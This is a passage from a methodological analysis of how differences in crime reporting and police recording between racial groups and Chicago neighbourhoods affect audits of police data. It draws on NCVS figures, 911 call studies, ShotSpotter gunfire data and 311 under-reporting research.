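Both halves of the 2024 sample represented the same country in the same year, so the difference between their results shows how much the questionnaire matters. The new questionnaire found 138.0 property crimes per 1,000 households and the old one found 97.6. The new total includes vandalism, which the old one left out, but even without vandalism it is 127.6, or 31% higher than the old total.

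The table compares the two by type of crime. Rates are per 1,000 people aged 12 or over for violent crimes and per 1,000 households for the rest. The last column gives the reporting rate from the old questionnaire.

| Crime | Old | New | Change | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 2.0 | 3.2 | +60% | 24% |
| Simple assault | 14.4 | 18.8 | +31% | 40% |
| Aggravated assault | 4.7 | 4.5 | −4% | 69% |
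| Robbery | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0% | 73% |
| Burglary | 8.2 | 9.7 | +18% | 41% |
| Car theft | 6.3 | 8.9 | +41% | 75% |
| Other theft | 79.3 | 104.6 | +32% | 25% |

Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, observes that the difference is generally larger for crimes that victims often don't report. This is clear for violence, but car theft is an odd exception, with a large increase even though victims report most car thefts.

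The pattern matters because a reporting rate is a share of all crimes, including those that respondents mention only when asked in the right way. According to the old questionnaire, police learned of 29.8 property crimes per 1,000 households in 2024, or about 30% of the total. If none of the additional crimes that the new questionnaire found (again leaving out vandalism) had been reported, the rate would be 23%. It would still be 30% if victims had reported the additional crimes as often as the others, and the police could have received exactly the same calls in both cases.

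An audit depends only on the ratio between groups' reporting rates, so a lower reporting rate does not by itself affect it. The ratio changes if better survey questions uncover more unreported crime in one group than in another. In an invented example, two groups each describe 100 crimes to interviewers, and police know of 50 in group A and 40 in group B, which gives a reporting ratio of 1.25. If a better questionnaire uncovers another 30 unreported crimes in group A and 10 in group B, the reporting rates fall to 38% and 36%, and the ratio falls to 1.06.

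We need reporting percentages based on the new questionnaire to tell whether anything like this happened to the ratios by race. Truman and Tapp's preliminary report for 2025 gives victimisation rates but no reporting percentages. The Bureau plans to publish its full report for 2025 in 2027. It released a comparison of the two questionnaires, *Victimization Estimates from the Redesigned NCVS Instrument, 2024*, on 9 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Justice Department Releases First Victimization Estimates From Redesigned National Crime Victimization Survey* (2026). An auditor can also calculate reporting rates from the 2024 data, since the Bureau planned a separate file for each questionnaire.

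### Raw gaps and adjusted gaps

Differences in the types of violent crime people suffered explain little of the 2023 gap in reporting rates between Black and white victims. Crimes more serious than simple assault made up 46% of violent victimisations of Black people that year and 37% of those of white people. If both groups had reported these crimes at the national rate of 51% and simple assaults at the national rate of 41%, the overall reporting rate would have been less than one point higher for Black victims than for white victims. The actual gap was 13.8 points. For 2024, the same calculation gives a difference of nearly 2 points, out of an actual gap of 2.7.

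Splitting violence into only two categories groups together incidents of very different severity. An aggravated assault can be a threat with a knife or a shooting, and victims report about 75% of crimes involving a firearm. A closer analysis would compare incidents with the same injuries and weapons, but the published tables by race do not allow this. Some evidence suggests that Black victims are more likely than white victims to report severe incidents but about equally likely to report milder ones, at least outside hate crimes. If so, a single ratio of Black to white reporting rates would be too low for robbery and too high for minor assaults.

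Researchers studying why people call the police have good reason to control for injuries, weapons and income, but an auditor estimating how many crimes are missing from police data usually has no reason to. If residents of one area report a smaller share of the assaults they suffer because those assaults are milder, the police data still contain a smaller share of the assaults there. An audit that uses all recorded assaults as its denominator has to correct for the whole difference, whatever caused it. Adjusting for weapons would be right only if the auditor also counted armed and unarmed assaults separately.

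### Why people report

The best-supported explanation is the seriousness of the crime. Xie and Baumer (2019), in *Crime Victims' Decisions to Call the Police*, review about 50 years of research and describe seriousness as the strongest correlate of reporting in many studies. In an influential early study, Gottfredson and Hindelang (1979) scored the harm done in personal crimes from the survey that preceded the NCVS and found that reporting depended largely on that score. They argued that harm mattered more than the victim's income, education or place of residence.

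Insurance probably explains much of the difference in reporting between car theft and other theft, but it can hardly explain a racial gap in reporting violence, because victims of violence seldom have an insurance claim to make. It could affect burglary reporting, since families without contents insurance have less to gain from a police report. If these families live mainly in poorer neighbourhoods, burglary reporting would be lower there. An auditor could not detect this in national figures on violent crime.

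The effect of distrust on reporting is harder to judge. Xie and Baumer report that race and age are the strongest predictors of attitudes to the police, with young people and non-white people more often dissatisfied. If dissatisfaction strongly discouraged reporting, both groups should report less than others. Young victims do report less. Police learned of 23% of violent crimes against people aged 12 to 17 in 2023 and 22% in 2024, compared with 58% in both years for people aged 65 or over. That gap is far larger than the racial one and hardly changed between the two years. Black victims, however, did not report less than white victims in either year. Age also affects more than trust, including whether the victim of a school fight sees it as a matter for the police.

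Some studies that directly measure trust in the police find that people with a poor opinion of the police report less crime, while others find high reporting even among them. Xie and Baumer suggest that the findings differ partly because some studies ask people whether they would report a crime and others ask victims whether they did. They also suggest that any effect of distrust would be hard to detect because most Americans view the police favourably.

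One early result may help to reconcile the findings. Garofalo (1977) found that people with a better opinion of the police reported more crime, but only when the crime was not very serious. People who distrust the police may still call them about a robbery but not about a stolen bicycle. If so, audits that use minor offences as the benchmark are the most likely to be distorted by differences in trust.

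The opposite argument, that people in poor or Black neighbourhoods call the police because they have nobody else to turn to, fits the 2023 figures for race. It fits the income figures only in 2024, when the poorest victims had the highest reporting rate. Neither set of figures tests the argument, because neither shows what else victims could have done. Xie and Baumer criticise most research for looking only at whether victims told the police. Victims often talk to family or friends first, and the advice they get influences what they do next, so the same crime could lead to a call to the police in one social circle and not in another.

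A victim too frightened to call the police may also be too frightened to mention the crime to a survey interviewer, and then it is missing from both the police file and the survey. Fear of reprisal should discourage reporting most when the victim knows the offender and may live with them, yet police learned of 48% of domestic violence in 2023 and 65% in 2024, compared with 45% and 51% of violence by strangers. Because the survey may miss frightened victims, these figures are not good evidence that fear has little effect. The same problem would affect a comparison of neighbourhoods if residents of one had more reason to fear offenders who live nearby.

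### From victims to neighbourhoods

An audit compares places, so a difference in reporting between Black and white victims can't be applied to it directly. Suppose Black victims report 53% of crimes and white victims 45%, wherever they live. The reporting rate is then 51% in a tract where 80% of victims are Black and the rest white, and 46% in a tract where 10% are Black. The ratio between the tracts' rates is 1.12, compared with 1.18 between the two racial groups, because both tracts are mixed.

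That calculation assumes that people report equally often wherever they live. If the neighbourhood itself affects reporting, the ratio between places can even point the other way. In this invented example, every victim in the mostly Black tracts is Black:

| | Black victims | Their reporting rate | White victims | Their reporting rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Black tracts | 500 | 45% | 0 | – | 45% |
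| Other tracts | 500 | 65% | 4,500 | 45% | 47% |
| All tracts | 1,000 | 55% | 4,500 | 45% | 47% |

Nationally, Black victims report crimes to the police at 1.22 times the rate of white victims. But the reporting rate in mostly Black tracts is slightly lower than in other tracts, with a ratio of 0.96. An auditor who used the national victim ratio to correct police data for differences between tracts would therefore correct it in the wrong direction.

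Survey tables by place generally use where the victim lives, while police files use where the crime happened. If someone from a mostly Black tract is robbed in the city centre and calls 911, the survey counts the report in the home tract and the police count the robbery in the centre. The difference matters little for burglary, which mostly happens at home, but it can matter a good deal for robbery and assault.

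Audits need research that compares reporting between neighbourhoods, but there is little of it. Xie and Lauritsen (2012), in *Racial context and crime reporting*, noted that few studies had examined whether racial differences in reporting depend on social context. The question comes from the sociologist Donald Black's theory that people's use of the law depends partly on their social standing relative to the other side. Testing it requires separate figures for each combination of victim and offender race, and some combinations are rare. Tapp and Coen estimate that about 57,000 violent incidents in 2024 had a Black victim and a white offender. In the half-sample, that is perhaps 20 incidents, far too few to split further by type of neighbourhood.

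Seven years later, Xie and Baumer still called the shortage of studies linking victims' reporting decisions to their surroundings a significant gap. Existing studies, including one Baumer published in 2002, have mostly found only small differences in reporting between neighbourhoods. This counts against the idea that residents of disadvantaged areas generally avoid the police. It is weaker evidence that an audit can ignore differences in reporting, because a difference that a survey would easily miss can still distort an audit's results.

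In the patrol example, burglary reporting rates of 46% in one area and 42% in the other were enough to change the verdict. A survey would need about 2,400 burglaries from each type of neighbourhood to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if its households were clustered, as they are in the NCVS. The 2024 half-sample contained at most about 570 burglaries nationwide, so a full sample would contain around 1,100. Even if a fifth of them came from mostly Black tracts, collecting 2,400 would take at least eleven years, and reporting habits could easily change in that time.

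A larger sample would provide enough data sooner. Xie and Baumer describe a plan to expand the NCVS until it can produce separate estimates for 22 states and for large cities within them. An auditor could then compare Chicago with Houston, for example, but comparing groups of tracts within Chicago would still require a survey with enough victims in each group.

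## Estimating reporting in one city: Chicago

Chicago is one of the few American cities with enough survey interviews to estimate how often its residents report crime. *Crime Reporting in Chicago* (Rezey and Lauritsen, 2022) compares NCVS interviews of Chicago residents from 1999 to 2018 with Chicago police figures and with survey answers from other large US cities. Serious violence and burglary were typically more common in Chicago than in the other cities, but Chicagoans reported these crimes at mostly similar rates and gave much the same reasons for calling or not calling the police.

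Distrust of the Chicago police is long-standing and well documented, so this counts against the idea that distrust lowers reporting across a whole city. The evidence is weaker if residents of the other large cities distrust their police just as much.

### Citywide rates

The NCVS always includes the largest metropolitan areas, which makes local estimates possible there. The Bureau of Justice Statistics used it to estimate crime reporting in the three largest areas from 1980 to 1998. Its Chicago area consists of the city and Cook, DuPage and McHenry counties, so it includes many suburbs.

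| Metropolitan area | Burglary | Robbery | Aggravated assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 61% | 53% | 56% |
| Chicago | 52% | 56% | 51% |
| Los Angeles | 50% | 49% | 50% |

A 1998 telephone survey covers the city alone. Smith, Steadman and colleagues (1999), in *Criminal Victimization and Perceptions of Community Safety in 12 Cities, 1998*, found that police learned of 38% of violent crimes and 38% of property crimes in Chicago, compared with 32% and 29% in New York and 34% and 33% in Los Angeles. The interviewers reached 1,124 Chicagoans in 790 households. At the rate of violence they found, the figure for violent crime is based on only about 76 crimes, so its margin of error is at least 11 percentage points. Still, Chicago did not have the lowest reporting rate in either survey. Rezey, Olson and Stemen (2025), in *Urban Victims of Nonlethal Gun Violence*, reach a similar result for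 nonfatal gun crimes, using NCVS data from 1996 to 2021.

None of these figures measures how reporting differs within Chicago. Suppose half of the city's burglaries happen in mostly Black tracts and half elsewhere, and residents report 50% overall. An auditor couldn't tell from that figure whether the rate was 50% everywhere, 60% in mostly Black tracts and 40% in the others, or the reverse. The reporting ratios in these three cases would be 1, 1.5 and 0.67. If an audit found 1.2 times as many patrol hours per recorded burglary in mostly Black tracts, the true disparity ratios would be 1.2, 1.8 and 0.8, respectively. Comparing Chicago with other cities doesn't help, because they could all have the same internal gap.

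The NCVS is too small to estimate reporting rates by neighbourhood, even in Chicago. Its 4,455 interviews in the Chicago area in 1999 would average about five per census tract even if all of them had been in the city.

### Legal cynicism and 911 calls

Police have 911 call data for every tract. Hagan, McCarthy and colleagues (2018) used these data in *Dual-process theory of racial isolation, legal cynicism, and reported crime* to study why residents of Black neighbourhoods call the police so often despite having such a low opinion of them.

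Robert Sampson and Dawn Bartusch introduced the concept of legal cynicism in 1998, based partly on research in Chicago. They noticed that people in segregated Black neighbourhoods could distrust the law and still strongly disapprove of teenage delinquency. Later researchers added that cynicism grows when police seem unable to keep people safe. Hagan and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of Black respondents said they would call the police about a burglary at home, though only 35% expected a proper response. They argue that cynicism, some of it unconscious, is associated with more calls, because people who feel unprotected keep asking for protection and have nobody else to ask.

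The measure of cynicism combines agreement with three statements in a 1994–1995 survey of Chicago residents, which had an average of ten respondents per tract. About a third of respondents agreed that police are not doing a good job of preventing crime in the neighbourhood, just over 40% agreed that police cannot maintain order on its streets, and 15% agreed that "laws are made to be broken".

The calls date from 2006 to 2008, more than a decade later. For property crime, Hagan and colleagues counted burglary and theft calls in each tract for each three-month period. About a quarter of all the calls they obtained matched another call on date and offence. The researchers removed these matching calls because they could be several neighbours reporting one crime, one person calling twice, or a data-entry error. The analysis covers 670 tracts.

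The study sorted the tracts into four equal groups by the Black share of their population in 1990. Tracts in the first group were less than 0.7% Black, and those in the fourth were more than 97.5% Black. The third group runs from 12.5% to 97.5%, so it combines tracts that an auditor would probably want to separate.

They then fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary more than pure chance would allow. In simplified form:

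log(expected calls) = a + b₂G₂ + b₃G₃ + b₄G₄ + other variables + u

G₂, G₃ and G₄ are each 1 for tracts in the group with that number and 0 otherwise, with the first group as the baseline. The term u allows each tract its own persistently high or low level of calls. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, raising e to the power of a coefficient gives a ratio. The coefficient for the fourth group in the first model is 0.718, and e^0.718 is 2.05, so these tracts had about 2.05 times the calls of otherwise similar tracts in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.59 to 2.65).

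The first model adjusts for the number of residents and addresses, poverty and related disadvantages, the Hispanic and immigrant shares, how long people stay in their homes, and calls in nearby tracts. The last model also adjusts for legal cynicism, population change in the 1990s, several other survey measures, imprisonment, home repossessions and the number of property crimes that police recorded. In that model the coefficient falls to 0.564, a ratio of 1.76 with an interval of 1.40 to 2.21.

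| Black share of residents, 1990 | Calls, first model | Calls, last model | Recorded crimes, first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7–12.5% | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 12.5–97.5% | 1.73 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Over 97.5% | 2.05 | 1.76 | 1.68 |

Police also received more calls from tracts where residents were more cynical. A one-unit rise on the cynicism scale was associated with 18% more calls in the first model that included it and 11% more in the last. Adding cynicism lowered the ratio for the fourth group only from 2.05 to 1.93, so most of the difference has some other source, although Hagan and colleagues describe cynicism as a substantial part of the link between race and calls. Fewer calls came from tracts where residents thought the police were fair and trustworthy, but this association was no longer statistically significant in the last model. The results for violent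 crime were similar, with generally larger differences by race and cynicism.

Before any adjustment, tracts with many Hispanic residents had fewer calls about property crime than other tracts. In the first model, the most Hispanic quarter of tracts had 36% more calls than the least Hispanic quarter. The difference reversed mainly because the model compares tracts with a similar Black share and similar poverty. In the last model the excess is 19%, and the interval for the ratio, 0.99 to 1.44, just includes no difference. An auditor correcting police files needs the unadjusted comparison, since the files contain the calls that people made, whatever their income. The 36% is therefore not evidence that police files cover Hispanic tracts unusually well.

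### More calls or more crime

Hagan and colleagues write that they "did not observe underreporting of victimization in African-American neighborhoods". Their data can't establish that, since more crime also produces more calls. Suppose a tract in the first group has 100 burglaries and thefts and its residents report 40. A tract in the fourth group with 2.05 times the calls has 82. Each row of this table would produce that number:

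| Crimes in the fourth-group tract | Reporting rate there | Calls | Reporting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 273 | 30% | 82 | 0.75 |
| 205 | 40% | 82 | 1.00 |
| 137 | 60% | 82 | 1.50 |

To choose between the rows, we need a count of crime that doesn't depend on calls to the police. The 1998 telephone survey gives a rough count. Smith and colleagues found 478 property crimes per 1,000 Black households in Chicago and 394 per 1,000 white households, a ratio of 1.21. If crime in the two groups of tracts differed by the same factor, a call ratio of 2.05 would imply a reporting ratio of about 1.7.

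I would not put that figure into an audit.

This estimate has several weaknesses. The survey is a decade older than the calls, compares households by race rather than tracts, and leaves out thefts from shops, which also generate calls. The call ratio is adjusted for poverty, but the crime ratio is not. The 1.21 figure is also uncertain. If the 790 households had been split evenly between Black and white, its interval would run from about 0.98 to 1.50, and an uneven split would probably make it wider.

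Hagan and colleagues tried to account for crime in two ways. One was to include police-recorded property crimes in their last model, but most of those records exist because somebody called the police. For example, two tracts might each have 100 burglaries, with residents reporting 60 in one and 40 in the other. If police record three-quarters of the reports, the tracts have 45 and 30 recorded burglaries, and both have 1.33 calls per recorded burglary. A model that fully adjusted for recorded crime would show no difference in reporting between them, although residents of the first tract report 1.5 times as often.

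The same adjustment can show a difference in reporting where there is none. If residents of each tract report 40 burglaries, but officers record 20 in the first and 30 in the second, the first has 2 calls per record and the second 1.33. The first tract's residents then seem 50% more likely to call, but only because police there record fewer of the burglaries reported to them.

The adjustment for crime was only partial. Each additional recorded crime raised expected calls by 0.8%. The average tract had about 31 recorded property crimes a quarter, so a tract with 10% more crimes had only about 2.5% more expected calls. If calls rose in proportion to crime, it would have had 10% more. The ratio of 1.76 may therefore still reflect some of the difference in crime between tracts.

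Their other control is better in principle because it doesn't depend on calls. It comes from a 2001–2003 survey that asked Chicagoans whether they or anyone in their household had been the victim of a violent or property crime in the neighbourhood. But the survey averaged only 4.6 respondents per tract. About 59% of all respondents counted as victims, so a share estimated from 4.6 people has a standard error of about 23 percentage points. A tract where half the residents have been victims will often look worse than one where two-thirds have. The survey also predates the calls by several years, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish one burglary from five.

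The measure showed no strong link to calls, with a coefficient of 0.075 (standard error 0.062) when it entered the model, but a measure this noisy could hardly have shown one. Noise in a regression's measure of crime can make race or cynicism appear to explain calls that are really due to crime.

The result on cynicism has the same problem. Two of the three statements are about whether police prevent crime and keep order in the neighbourhood, and people who live where burglaries are common have good reason to say they don't. High crime would then produce both the cynical answers and the calls. The gap of more than ten years between the survey and the calls doesn't rule this out, because high-crime neighbourhoods often stay that way for decades. If people in safer places trust the police more, trust could be linked to fewer calls for the same reason.

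Another way to separate willingness to report from the amount of crime is to ask everyone about the same imaginary crimes. *The Impact of Community and Individual Characteristics on Citizen Cooperation* (O'Neil, 1976) did this in a telephone survey of 1,209 Chicagoans. Black respondents were slightly more inclined than white respondents to say they would call the police, but race accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in answers. Respondents' expectations of what their neighbours would do about a suspicious person accounted for about 8%.

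O'Neil also found that people who had called the police before and been dissatisfied were still more inclined to call than people who had never called. This is consistent with people continuing to rely on the police reluctantly, but people who call readily would also have had more chances to be dissatisfied. Differences between community areas, the 70-odd districts that Chicago uses for planning and statistics, fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). With about 16 respondents per area, the survey could easily have missed a difference large enough to change an audit's result. The answers are also fifty years old, and people don't always do what they tell an interviewer they would do.

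Overall, the Chicago evidence suggests that people in Black neighbourhoods are unlikely to be generally reluctant to call the police. The reporting ratio could still be somewhat below 1, or well above it.

### Recording after the call

Police don't record a crime for every call they receive. In the average tract, Hagan and colleagues counted about 41 calls about property crime per quarter and about 31 property crimes in police files, or 76 records for every 100 calls. Some of the records came from crimes that nobody phoned in to 911, so this ratio of totals isn't the share of calls that officers wrote up. The count of calls also excludes duplicates. If duplicates were as common among property calls as among the rest, including them would give about 57 records per 100 calls.

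An auditor needs to know whether this proportion differs between neighbourhoods. A study published in 1980 compared calls with the crimes police verified in 74 Chicago community areas. Police verified about 83% of calls about serious property crimes, 76% of calls about serious crimes against people and 64% of calls about lesser offences. The rates varied little between areas, and neither race nor income explained the variation. If that still held, the auditor could concentrate on differences in reporting.

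In the first models for 2006–2008, tracts that were almost entirely Black had 2.05 times the calls of tracts with almost no Black residents, but only 1.68 times the recorded property crimes. That is about 18% fewer records per call (1.68/2.05 = 0.82). Hagan and colleagues did not test this difference. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for the ratio would run from 0.58 to 1.15. The real interval is probably narrower, because both models use the same tracts, but equal recording remains possible.

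A shortfall may have innocent explanations. Callers in Black tracts may report more incidents that turn out not to be crimes, or the duplicate check may have missed calls from several people about the same incident. But officers may also arrive too late to find the caller, or be less willing to write a report in these tracts, and in those cases real, reported crimes would be missing from the files.

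An audit's conclusion can depend on whether it corrects only for residents' reporting or also for police recording. Suppose residents of mostly Black tracts report crimes at 1.18 times the rate of other residents, which is the pooled national ratio for Black and white victims of violence. Suppose also that an audit comparing those tracts with others finds a disparity ratio of 0.9 in patrol hours per recorded crime. Correcting for reporting alone raises the ratio to 1.06, so mostly Black tracts get slightly more patrol time per actual crime. If police also record reported crimes in those tracts at only 0.82 times the rate elsewhere, the ratio becomes 0.87, and those tracts get less.

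Survey data give a partial check on how fully police in the wider Chicago area recorded the crimes reported to them. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that in the early 1980s, area residents said that somewhat more burglaries had been reported than police files contained. The files should have contained more, since they included burglaries of businesses and the survey did not. The gap later narrowed, which could mean that recording improved. But the survey estimates have a margin of error of at least 4 burglaries per 1,000 people, and the police figures combine many suburban departments with Chicago's.

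More recent checks on the Chicago police examined how they classify crimes. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of CPD Assault-Related Crime Statistics* (2014) found that police had misclassified 3.1% of assault-related events from 2012, well within the 10% that the FBI accepts. The city's public data portal matched the department's own database. The figures sent to the state, which passes them to the FBI, were much less accurate because police had failed to count each victim separately when an assault had several. NBC Chicago's *IG Audit Finds Chicago Police Underreported Assaults* reports that this undercounted victim offences in the sample by 24%.

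An auditor should therefore take Chicago's assault counts from the portal rather than from FBI totals for that period, and remember that a survey counts victims while the portal counts incidents. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's audit does not show whether officers write reports when they should. It examined existing reports without trying to verify their accuracy, so it could not have found an assault that an officer never wrote up.

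Anyone can make a first comparison of calls and records with the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Socioeconomic and City Data Comparison Dashboard*, which maps dispatched 911 calls and recorded crimes alongside census figures on race, income and education. But it sorts calls by priority and crimes by category, so users can't match burglary calls with burglary records. An auditor would need call-level data for that, preferably with the code the officer used to close each call.

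### Response times

Slow police responses could affect both reporting and recording. A victim who waited two hours last time may not call again, and a witness may leave before the officer arrives. No Chicago data measure either effect, and until recently it was hard to tell where police responded slowly.

In 2011 a neighbourhood association from Austin, on the West Side, and the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois sued the city, alleging that it discriminated in how it sent police to 911 calls. The Chicago Office of Inspector General later tried to test whether response times were fair across the city but couldn't, because officers had so often failed to log when they arrived. Several South and West Side organisations told its staff that police came slowly or not at all. Those accounts are a reason to look for a disparity, but they come from only a few groups and can't show how large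 any disparity is.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026) reports that officers logged an arrival time for only 49.3% of 6.5 million dispatched calls from 2017 to 2021. By 2025 the share had risen to 59.6%, still far below the 80% target the city agreed to when it settled the lawsuit in 2021.

The follow-up also cites a consultant's analysis of 2024 calls. The citywide median response time for the most urgent calls was 11 minutes. Englewood was the fastest district, at 7.8 minutes, and South Chicago was the slowest, at 18.8. Both are on the South Side, so comparing the South Side with the rest of the city would hide the largest gap between districts.

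Missing arrival times make even this gap uncertain. Suppose officers log arrival times for 60 of 100 calls. The true median would be about the 10th-fastest logged time if the 40 missing responses were all faster than the logged ones, and about the 50th-fastest if they were all slower. Two districts with quite different published medians could therefore have the same true median, particularly if officers in one of them tend to skip the log when they are busy.

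The police department planned to introduce a new dispatch system in autumn 2026 that records arrivals automatically. The system should make districts easier to compare, but response times from before and after the change will not be directly comparable. If officers had tended not to log slow responses, the median recorded response time would rise as soon as the system started, even if nobody waited any longer.

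## Measuring reporting without a survey

Neither victim surveys nor counts of 911 calls can give a reporting rate for a group of tracts. An auditor therefore needs either a count of incidents that doesn't depend on callers or a way to infer from the calls how readily people make them.

### Calls about gunfire that sensors detect

Gunfire is unusual among crimes because machines can count it. ShotSpotter, a system that many US cities have bought, uses microphones on rooftops and poles to locate bangs. Software and human analysts classify each sound, and the police are alerted if it is judged to be a gunshot. An auditor can then calculate what share of the detected incidents in each area also led to a 911 call, and work out the reporting ratio for gunfire from those shares.

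Carr and Doleac (2016), in *The geography, incidence, and underreporting of gun violence*, did this for the four police districts of Washington, DC, that had sensors, using data from January 2011 to June 2013. They couldn't easily match calls to shots, because the call records usually give the caller's address rather than the place where the gun went off. Instead they counted detections and calls in each district for every hour, and estimated how many extra calls each detected incident brings:

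calls = a + b × detected incidents + controls

The regression controls for the district, the hour of the day, the month, the year and the number of calls 24 hours earlier, because the hours with the most gunfire are also busy in other ways. Adding these controls lowers the estimate from 0.64 to 0.22 extra 911 calls of all kinds per gunfire incident. For calls that specifically report gunshots, the estimate changes little, from 0.14 to 0.12. Carr and Doleac conclude that 12.4% of gunfire incidents lead to such a call. Since the regression counts calls, the share of incidents reported would be lower than 12.4% if several neighbours phoned about the same shots.

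The rate was 9.3% in District 3, 10.6% in District 6, 12.5% in District 7 and 18.0% in District 5. The highest rate is 1.9 times the lowest, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 3.1. Comparing only the highest and lowest of the four districts somewhat exaggerates the gap, but even a ratio of 1.2 is enough to reverse the conclusions of some audits.

Carr and Doleac had crime reports for Oakland, California, but no 911 calls. About 6.4% of detected gunfire there led to a recorded assault with a dangerous weapon, compared with 2.3% in Washington. This difference doesn't show that Oakland's residents call 911 more readily, because the percentage also depends on how often people shoot at somebody rather than into the air, and on whether officers write a report.

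*Citizen Responses to Gunfire in St. Louis* (Huebner, Lentz and Schafer, 2019) comes closer to what an audit by race needs. Sensors in St. Louis detected 18,538 gunfire incidents between 2014 and 2018, and 31.6% of them led to a 911 call. Huebner and colleagues estimated how the odds of a call (the chance of a call divided by the chance of none) varied between small census areas. After they adjusted for poverty and other disadvantages, the odds were 20% lower for each standard deviation increase in the Black share of residents. Also adjusting for violent crime and non-emergency complaints reduced this difference to 14%. The odds were also 8% lower for each standard deviation increase in violent crime. The finding on gunfire calls that Brantingham and colleagues cite comes from this research.

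The St. Louis brief says majority Black neighbourhoods are about 20% less likely to call, which overstates the result for a given step in racial composition. From a starting rate of 31.6%, a 20% fall in the odds lowers the rate to about 27%, a reporting ratio of 0.86. The 14% fall in the odds gives a ratio of 0.90. Both ratios hold poverty constant, whereas an auditor would use the raw ratio to correct police files.

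These results show the opposite pattern from the national survey, in which Black victims of violence report at least as often as white victims. Both could be right, because most people who call about gunfire are bystanders who may not know whether anyone was hit, while a robbery victim has a personal reason to call. In St. Louis, the odds of a call were nearly three times as high when the shooting was a homicide.

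The share of gunshots reported to police also depends on how many people hear them. In a survey of Portland, Oregon, *Reporting Gunshots* found that 11.5% of respondents who had heard gunshots called 911. If each person who hears a shot has a one-in-ten chance of calling, whatever the others do, police get at least one call for about 27% of shots that three people hear and 65% of shots that ten people hear. A densely populated neighbourhood can therefore report a much larger share of its gunfire than a sparsely populated one, even if its residents are no more likely to call. The same gap is unlikely for burglary, which the household itself usually reports.

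### False alarms and missed shots

Sensors sometimes mistake fireworks for gunfire, so Carr and Doleac left out New Year's Eve, New Year's Day and the week of 4 July, which removed 54% of the incidents Washington's sensors detected in 2011. They also cite a ShotSpotter-funded study in which staff at seven police departments guessed what share of alerts were real. The answers ranged from 50% to 97% and averaged 67%. If a third of Washington's remaining alerts were false and nobody phoned about them, residents reported about 18.5% of real gunfire rather than 12.4%.

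False alarms cancel out of the reporting ratio only if they make up the same share of alerts in both areas. Suppose the sensors record 100 incidents in each of two areas, and residents report 15 of them in each. If 90 of the incidents in area A were gunfire but only 60 of those in area B, the true reporting rates are 17% and 25%. The ratio of A's rate to B's is then 0.67, but using all the alerts would give 1.

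An auditor can't just count false gunshot alerts, because the shooter and the shell casings may be gone by the time officers arrive. Chicago's inspector general found that officers recorded evidence of a gun crime at fewer than 10% of the alerts they answered (cited in Type Investigations, 2024), but the remaining alerts weren't necessarily false. 911 callers also make mistakes. In Kansas City, alerts were only 15% more likely than 911 calls to be classed as unfounded, according to the National Institute of Justice.

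Sensors also miss real gunfire. Type Investigations compared alerts with police records of outdoor shootings and reckless gunfire in the parts of Chicago that had sensors, from January 2023 to August 2024. More than 20% of these incidents had no alert within half a mile and one hour. The detection rate was 86% in February 2023 and 70% that July. The police department's list showed no alert for 41% of the shootings that hit someone. SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, disputes the analysis and says its system exceeded the 90% detection rate its contract required.

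Shots that the sensors miss have little effect on the estimate if the auditor calculates the share of detected incidents that led to a call, provided residents report missed and detected shots at the same rate. Dividing all calls by all alerts is riskier because the result also depends on the share of shots the sensors detect. If residents of two areas each report 20 of 100 shootings, but sensors detect 90 in one area and 70 in the other, the first area has 22 calls per 100 alerts and the second has 29.

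### Where cities put the sensors

Cities buy gunshot sensors for their most violent areas. In St. Louis, the sensors covered about 8% of the city, in neighbourhoods with more Black residents, more poverty and more violence than elsewhere. An audit may therefore have plenty of sensor data for mostly Black tracts and almost none for the mostly white tracts it compares them with. The few mostly white tracts with sensors are probably more violent than those without, so they don't represent them well.

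The sensors may also make residents less likely to phone the police, because they know a microphone will send an alert. In Kansas City, 911 calls about shots fell after the sensors arrived but the number of shooting victims did not, according to Route Fifty's *What cities should know about ShotSpotter technology* (2024). The number of calls in Chicago did not change. Where calls do fall, the sensors lower the reporting rate in the area they cover, so an auditor shouldn't apply that rate to the rest of the city.

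Chicago had sensors in 12 police districts on the South and West Sides. WBEZ (2024) published police counts for three of the most violent districts from January 2018 to March 2024. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| District | Alerts without a 911 call | Alerts with a 911 call | Share with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Englewood | 17,775 | 5,719 | 24% |
| Calumet | 23,316 | 8,865 | 28% |
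| Harrison | 15,030 | 6,040 | 29% |

Across all the districts with sensors, police received nearly three times as many alerts without a call as with one, so just over a quarter of alerts came with a call. WBEZ describes the gap as particularly wide in the most violent districts, but in Calumet and Harrison the share with a call was slightly above the overall share. There were too many alerts for chance to explain the difference between Englewood and Harrison, a ratio of 1.18, but differences in false alarms or in how dispatchers link calls to alerts could explain it.

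Errors in linking 911 calls to alerts are a real concern, because two sources disagree on how often someone called about gunshot victims whom officers helped after an alert. According to South Side Weekly, the police report behind these counts lists 349 such cases with a 911 call and 103 without one between 2021 and 2024, so someone called in 77% of cases. Police records that Type Investigations obtained for December 2020 to May 2024 show 498 such victims and only 30 cases without a call, which puts the rate at 94%. The periods largely overlap, so most of the difference probably comes from how calls were matched to alerts. Both rates are at least about three times the rate for all alerts, which suggests that Chicagoans rarely leave a shooting with a victim unreported.

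Researchers have also tracked calls per detected shooting over time, notably after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Nobody can do this for Chicago today because the city's sensors stopped sending alerts to police on 23 September 2024. Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) describes growing frustration that the mayor had still not replaced them.

### Repeated reports of the same problem

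Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, measure reporting from the reports alone. They study 311 systems, which residents use to tell a city about problems such as potholes and fallen trees. They prove that an analyst who discards duplicate reports can't use report counts to distinguish an area with few problems from one where residents are reluctant to report them.

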